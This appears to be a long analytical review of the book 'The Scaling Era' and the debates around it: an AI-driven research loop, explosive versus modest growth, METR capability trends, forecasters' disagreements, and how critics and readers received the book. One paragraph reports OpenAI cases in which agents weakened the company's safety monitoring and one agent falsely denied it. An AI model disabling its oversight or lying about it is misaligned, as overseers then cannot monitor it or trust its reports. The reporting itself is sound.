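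| Doubling | Months, if each takes 1.3 times the work of the last | Months, if each takes 2.5 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Third | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| Fifth | 1.4 | 19.5 |
| Sixth | 0.9 | 24.4 |
| Total | 21.1 | 90.1 |

The first loop makes the software 64 times as efficient in less than two years, while the second takes seven and a half. A loop speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last. Shulman estimates 1.25 to 1.35 times as much, so the loop would speed up even if the true figure were somewhat higher. Taken literally, the first loop would fit infinitely many doublings into 23 months, so something has to stop it. Shulman thinks progress would slow as software approached the limits of the available hardware, but only after AI had become far more capable than people.

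The example leaves out any work that AI can't speed up. If every doubling also needed three months of experiments, no number of AI researchers could get the doubling time below three months. Shulman acknowledges that other necessary inputs could become bottlenecks, and that some apparent software progress came from having more chips to experiment on. His eight-month figure comes from a period when companies were buying chips very quickly, so it may overstate how fast researchers could make progress with a fixed supply. This seems the best reason to doubt his version of the loop.

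Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates on a similar loop. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that automated researchers could then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. If so, a lead of a few months over China could decide who holds military power, so he expected the American government to take charge of a project with security like that of the Manhattan Project. His political argument depends on the loop, because a short lead matters much less if progress is gradual. Christiano also worries that models and research secrets could be stolen, but he wants the labs to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect them.

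### Explosive growth or half a percentage point

Shulman then applies the loop to factories. Robots would be scarce at first, so AIs would direct human workers through phones and headsets. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, which he calculates is enough machinery by mass for a billion human-sized robots. To double all industry in one year, a factory has to pay for itself in about a year instead of ten, which makes capital roughly ten times as expensive. But he thinks mass production, better designs and cheap expertise would cut costs by about as much. The number of robots would then double in less than a year, and later every few months.

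Cowen thinks AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Patel has said that the book includes Cowen's case against explosive growth. Cowen made that case on stage in 2024, more than a year after Shulman's interview, in reply to Patel's version of the argument for an explosion. He pointed out that government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy, and argued that they would be slow to use AI well and that better organisations might take 30 years to replace them. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) adds that less productive sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy over time, an effect economists call cost disease.

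The slow half of the economy can't explain Cowen's figure by itself. If half the economy didn't grow and the other half grew by 40 per cent, total growth would be 20 per cent. Cost disease would shrink the fast half's share over time, but probably not quickly enough to keep growth near normal in the early years. So Cowen's figure also depends on his more general claim that other things hold growth back when intelligence becomes plentiful. His examples include energy, regulation and people who don't want their world to change. AI might help bring a drug to market in ten years instead of twenty, but the drug would still have to go through clinical trials. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although how to provide it is well known.

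Patel replied that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers, and that China had grown by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around 200 dollars a head, and that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5 per cent. He doubted that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a much smaller population could not support today's economy, though he argued that a shrinking population does more harm than a growing one does good. He also said that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years. After 35 years, the economy would be about 19 per cent bigger than without it, a large gain but far smaller than in Shulman's robot scenario.

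Shulman and Cowen differ on whether AI and robots can replace nearly everything people now contribute to production. If they can, a robot industry can build more of itself without waiting for hospitals and universities to catch up. If some necessary input still has to come from people or institutions, it will limit growth however cheap intelligence becomes. Shulman's figures describe what would be physically possible, while Cowen's reflect what societies have been willing and able to do. Neither man estimated how long regulations would last if a rival country could double its industry every year by dropping them.

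### What happened in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts a length as within reach when the model succeeds half the time. On its mostly software-based tasks, the length within reach had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set. Shulman's loop needs AI that can do substantial research work, and these results make that much more plausible. But they don't show how much harder each new idea is to find, or whether the gains would continue without more chips. Cowen's forecast is also compatible with them, because a model can get much better at programming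 while most of the economy takes years to make use of it. In the November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right about the speed of progress.

OpenAI's reports of misbehaving agents bear more on the argument about takeover. The company had published 19 cases by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later it described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied it. These cases show that ordinary training can produce agents that undermine human oversight, which counts against the view that current methods are good enough, but they do not show that the agents had a lasting goal of gaining power. OpenAI suggested that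 the agents might just have been too persistent with their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Shulman could fairly point out that people caught these agents, though published cases can't include any that nobody noticed.

### Two forecasters in the same room

By late 2026 Patel was no longer a neutral host on this subject. He defended his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Three days later he released a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

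Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says he had expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but they "ended up agreeing on a lot more". He reports that Kokotajlo puts the odds of an intelligence explosion producing AIs better than any human expert before 2029 above 50 per cent, and that Erdil puts them around 20 per cent. In the conversation, Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Both men thought the gap between their estimates was fairly small, and that even the lower figure meant the world needed a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty with it.

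Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people would probably still be alive in a couple of years but would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

Erdil also traced most of the disagreement to one claim, that AIs with a fixed supply of chips could improve their own software many times over before progress faded. He thought the evidence was too weak to make this likely. Shulman and Cowen never had the chance to narrow their disagreement like this, although Patel raised some of the same points with both. But Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed less to begin with. Both work on AI and take an explosion seriously, so their agreement doesn't suggest that Cowen would have agreed too.

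They still disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AIs that can beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

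## How reviewers and readers received the book, and how Leech replied

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed more than Patel had expected, and critics of *The Scaling Era* think its speakers also have too much in common. Other reviewers admire how openly the speakers disagree. Both groups are partly right, because nearly everyone in the book believes AI matters enormously, but they disagree about most of what follows from that. Leech answered several reviews on 12 November 2025 in a short, often sarcastic note on the book-rating site Goodreads.

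### A record made by insiders

A reviewer in American Affairs points out that Patel recorded an elite, whereas oral historians have usually recorded people far from power. The broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers, and the Works Progress Administration, an American government agency of the 1930s, collected the memories of formerly enslaved people. The reviewer still values Patel's conversations as a primary source, because outsiders have written poor accounts of what the AI industry believes. The conversations will look self-obsessed if AI turns out to be unremarkable, but if it transforms the world, people may read them as they now read early debates about nuclear weapons.

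Pete, a reader on Goodreads, compares the book with the Internet History Podcast, which interviewed the people behind the commercial internet many years after the events. Patel's guests spoke before they knew how things would turn out, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit. A historian would still prefer the full, dated transcripts to the book's excerpts, but Patel's podcast provides those.

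The same American Affairs essay calls the book "a community talking to itself". The book has no excerpt from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks LLMs are a dead end, or from Gary Marcus, who has built a career on arguing that scaling will hit fundamental limits. Sebastian Gebski, a reader, also said it lacked a sceptical voice, and called much of the material "subtle marketing". Another reader, TK, found it too centred on Silicon Valley, and a third, Grace, was surprised by how often Open Philanthropy appeared compared with research scientists.

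The publisher invites this criticism by advertising the book as the "first comprehensive and contemporary portrait" of the technology. If it includes the head of Meta, it should probably also include LeCun, the best-known doubter among Meta's scientists. Chollet argues that LLMs lack real intelligence, but he makes most of that case alone. A reader who finds a flaw in his argument may conclude that the sceptics are wrong, even though LeCun or Marcus might have argued the point differently. Patel's later interviews with Sutton and Karpathy help podcast listeners, but they came too late for the book.

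The charge of marketing fits some speakers much better than others. Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg benefit if readers believe in their products, but Yudkowsky wants to halt large training runs and Cowen expects only modest growth from AI.

American Affairs also argues that if the book were merely hype, its speakers would agree more. Their disagreement is decent evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't show that the selection of speakers is balanced, because people can argue about whether AGI is five or twenty years away while all assuming what LeCun and Marcus deny. Arena praises Patel and Leech for choosing "to preserve rather than resolve the contradictions", but admits that this can frustrate anyone who wants to know what to think.

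Readers came away with very different impressions. Blazej Banaszewski finished the book in two evenings, found its excitement "highly contagious", and was left with the sense that anyone who dismisses the coming transformation is resistant, ignorant or deluded. A well-argued chapter by LeCun might have tempered that reaction. Another Goodreads reviewer mainly learned how little the speakers understand their own work, and credited Patel with asking the questions that exposed it.

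### Taking the companies at their word

Leech made the most revealing comment on the book's neutrality in February 2026, when a member of a reading group asked him in a question-and-answer session whether AI companies could ever earn enough to justify their spending. He replied that one purpose of the book is to suggest that "we should largely take these companies at their word", according to Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*.

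In context, Leech was mostly talking about the companies' intentions, although this remark sounds like an admission that the book takes their side. The companies say they want to build a system that improves itself and can then solve nearly every other problem. Leech thinks they mean it, because their public statements have been consistently ambitious and because he doubts that most of the founders are motivated only by money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, held no equity in the company for many years, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away much of their wealth, although Leech wasn't sure that the pledges are binding.

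Believing that a company is trying to build superintelligence is different from believing that it will succeed. In the same session, Leech told the group not to defer automatically to lab leaders, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before. He called Amodei's prediction of a Nobel-level model within a year frustratingly vague. Labs can buy impressive results on particular tests, but only by spending heavily. OpenAI reportedly spent about 3 million dollars on one evaluation of roughly 1,000 ARC puzzles. Leech also gave a 15 per cent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst within 18 months, and expected heavy automation of software engineering within three years but not of most other professions.

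Leech suggested judging claims of superhuman ability by whether a computer can check the answer automatically. It often can in mathematics and programming, but nobody has an automatic way to recognise a great poem or a promising new theory of physics, and Leech advises more scepticism about claims in those areas. His test would be useful to anyone reading the book, though it is better at finding where progress is likely than at ruling it out elsewhere.

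So Leech is not a mouthpiece for the labs, but the remark means that at least one of the two authors wanted to persuade readers to take the companies' stated aims seriously. A book can do that and still be fair, but it is not neutral. Readers can also easily miss the distinction between intentions and forecasts, because a chief executive often expresses both in the same paragraph and only Patel is there to separate them.

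### Half of the code at Google

Mindaugas Mozūras, another Goodreads reviewer, accused the book of hype, citing its sentence "At Google, LLMs now complete 50 percent of code characters." Mozūras quoted Google's original wording, which also mentions that engineers accept 37 per cent of suggestions, and called the book's shorter version a misrepresentation. Leech took Mozūras to mean that the true share was 37 per cent of 50 per cent, or about 18 per cent. Mozūras never does that multiplication, though it is the most natural explanation of the complaint. Leech conceded that Google's sentence is "frankly unclear" but said that the accompanying graph supports the book.

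Leech is right about the arithmetic. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, define the two figures separately. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions that engineers accept, divided by the number that stay on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer isn't typing. The share of code, which the graph plots, is

accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters).

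This second calculation excludes rejected suggestions. Suppose an engineer sees 1,000 suggestions and accepts 370 of them, each 20 characters long, so the AI contributes 7,400 characters. If the engineer types another 7,400 by hand, the acceptance rate is 37 per cent and the AI's share of the characters is 50 per cent. Multiplying the two percentages would reduce the AI's share to account for the 630 rejected suggestions, which were never counted in it.

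The sentence after the one Mozūras quotes settles the matter even without the graph. In it, Chandra and Tabachnyk say that engineers now complete as many characters with AI assistance as they type manually. Google's earlier post, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, also lists the acceptance rate, 25 per cent, separately from the share of code that came from the AI, which was only 2.6 per cent.

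The book's sentence is still too loose. Google's formula leaves copied and pasted code out of the denominator, so the AI's share of all new characters must have been below 50 per cent. If a fifth of new characters were pasted, the share would have been 40 per cent. The formula also counts accepted suggestions that engineers later delete. Leech's paraphrase, that models were writing half of new Google code, omits these qualifications too.

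More importantly, AI can write half of the characters without doing half of the work. Chandra and Tabachnyk note that engineers must spend time reviewing the suggestions, and that a programmer using AI increasingly becomes a reviewer. The percentages in the earlier Google post also differ, with AI completing just over 3 per cent of the code while engineers took 6 per cent less time for each round of coding. A reader who takes the book's sentence to mean that AI had replaced half of Google's programming would be badly misled, although Mozūras objected to something else.

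Google has since published newer figures. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported twice that share for 2024, so the two series almost certainly count different things, and the newer figure neither confirms nor refutes the sentence in the book.

Mozūras noticed "a couple of these instances" and suspected there were more. The one example in the review does not show inflated arithmetic, which weakens the charge but doesn't clear the rest of the book. Mozūras also complains that in one place a single pessimistic sentence comes before pages of hype. Google's data is irrelevant to that complaint because it is about emphasis.

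### Definitions, difficulty and brains

A reviewer in the AI Policy Bulletin, whom Leech quotes on Goodreads, complains that the book "doesn't define terms or pause for context". Leech calls the review "remarkably bad" and rightly replies that the book does define terms, pointing to its 140 definitions. Some are of words so basic, such as "learning", that other reviewers objected to their inclusion. Leech also points out that the reviewer praises the glossary as one of the book's most valuable parts.

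But readers can struggle even when every term is defined. Itay, who reviewed the book in Hebrew, found the conversations full of jargon and eventually got frustrated with reading all the notes and then finding his place in the text again. American Affairs says the book offers newcomers help that the podcast doesn't, yet finds it denser than many of the original interviews, because Patel and Leech kept the hardest passages and cut most of the material between them. A definition doesn't explain why a speaker brought up a term, so the AI Policy Bulletin's complaint about missing context is stronger than its complaint about missing definitions.

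Other readers had an easier time. One who works outside technology learned "a huge amount" and found that a common theme held the quick changes of speaker together. Another, saahityaedams, found that the lack of a narrative made the book disjointed but also easy to read in breaks at work. Kevin Whitaker, on Goodreads, doubted that many people would benefit, because anyone who knows enough to follow the discussion probably listens to the podcast already. He was too pessimistic, judging by the readers from outside the field who enjoyed the book, but his view fits the complaints from podcast listeners who found little new in it.

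The Wall Street Journal reviewed the book together with one by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, and objected to how both describe the brain. In a passage Leech quotes on Goodreads, the reviewer says that bits and operations per second "don't apply" to brains and "create a false hope of comparison". Leech replied sarcastically that either computational neuroscience must be a fake field or the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle must be false. Computational neuroscientists study the brain as a system that processes information, and the principle says that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, which would include those in the brain.

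That is a good answer to anyone who thinks computation has nothing to do with brains, but it doesn't justify any particular number. Estimating how many operations per second match a brain requires deciding how much detail a simulation needs. It might need to track only which neurons fire, or also the chemistry inside each connection. The resulting estimates could differ greatly, and a computer that runs enough operations still needs the right program. The Journal's reviewer would have had a stronger case for calling such comparisons very uncertain. The objection also doesn't affect some of the speakers' arguments about brains, such as Shulman's comparison of primates, which uses neuron counts, not operations per second.

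Leech was happier with the New Yorker, and quotes its remark that Patel asks "detailed questions that no one else even knows to ask". Readers mostly agree, although TK thought that Patel sometimes talks too much and that some simple questions got one-line answers. Patel's specialized questions also help explain why the book is difficult, because only specialists can easily follow the answers.

### What governments should do

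The reviewer in American Affairs writes that the book has "quite little to say for policymakers". Patel doesn't discuss export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips abroad, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. The reviewer blames Silicon Valley's culture, in which people tend to look for technical solutions and treat policymaking as someone else's job. Patel has defended export controls in other writing.

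The reviewer probably works in policy, since the American Affairs essay calls the AI policy writer Dean Ball a colleague and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists the essay among its own commentary. Someone who works in policy will naturally notice what the book lacks for policymakers, but general readers noticed it too. One, reviewing the book on Goodreads in October 2025, wanted more on regulation but accepted that a collection of interviews can't cover everything.

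saahityaedams, by contrast, found "a very thorough discussion" of what AI means for society and public policy, if only from a Western perspective, and Arena thinks Patel's questions are at their best on geopolitics. The reviewers are probably talking about different things. The book has a good deal on what AI might do to countries and much less on which laws they should pass. It could have said more without taking sides on when AGI will arrive. American Affairs describes a set of "no regrets" policies, such as better cybersecurity and independent testing of models, which their supporters think worthwhile even if scaling stalls.

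The omission fits Patel's stated aim. Near the end of the book, in a line that saahityaedams quotes, he writes that he wanted to convey how life feels "in the midst of the scaling era". A record of how insiders think doesn't need to propose laws. But the book also asks whether AI might seize power, and readers alarmed by the safety chapter will reasonably want to know what a government could do about it.

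### Ratings and endorsements

By February 2026, 303 people had rated the book on Goodreads. Of these, 89 gave it five stars, 140 gave four, 57 gave three, 11 gave two and 6 gave one. The average was just under four stars, and about three quarters of the ratings were four or five.

These figures show that most people who chose the book and rated it liked it. Many were already fans of the podcast. Another 566 users had marked the book as one they were currently reading. Some of them had presumably given up and will never rate it, so the average may somewhat overstate how much readers liked it. The ratings also don't measure accuracy, since few readers will have checked details such as Google's definition of a code character.

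The book's endorsements are even weaker evidence, because publishers print only favourable ones. The bookseller The Nile lists two of them under "Critics Review", though neither is a review. One is from Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive is one of the book's speakers. The other is from the writer Patrick McKenzie, who thinks a book about AI has to teach readers more than they would learn by spending the same hours with a newly released LLM, and that this one "handily passes".
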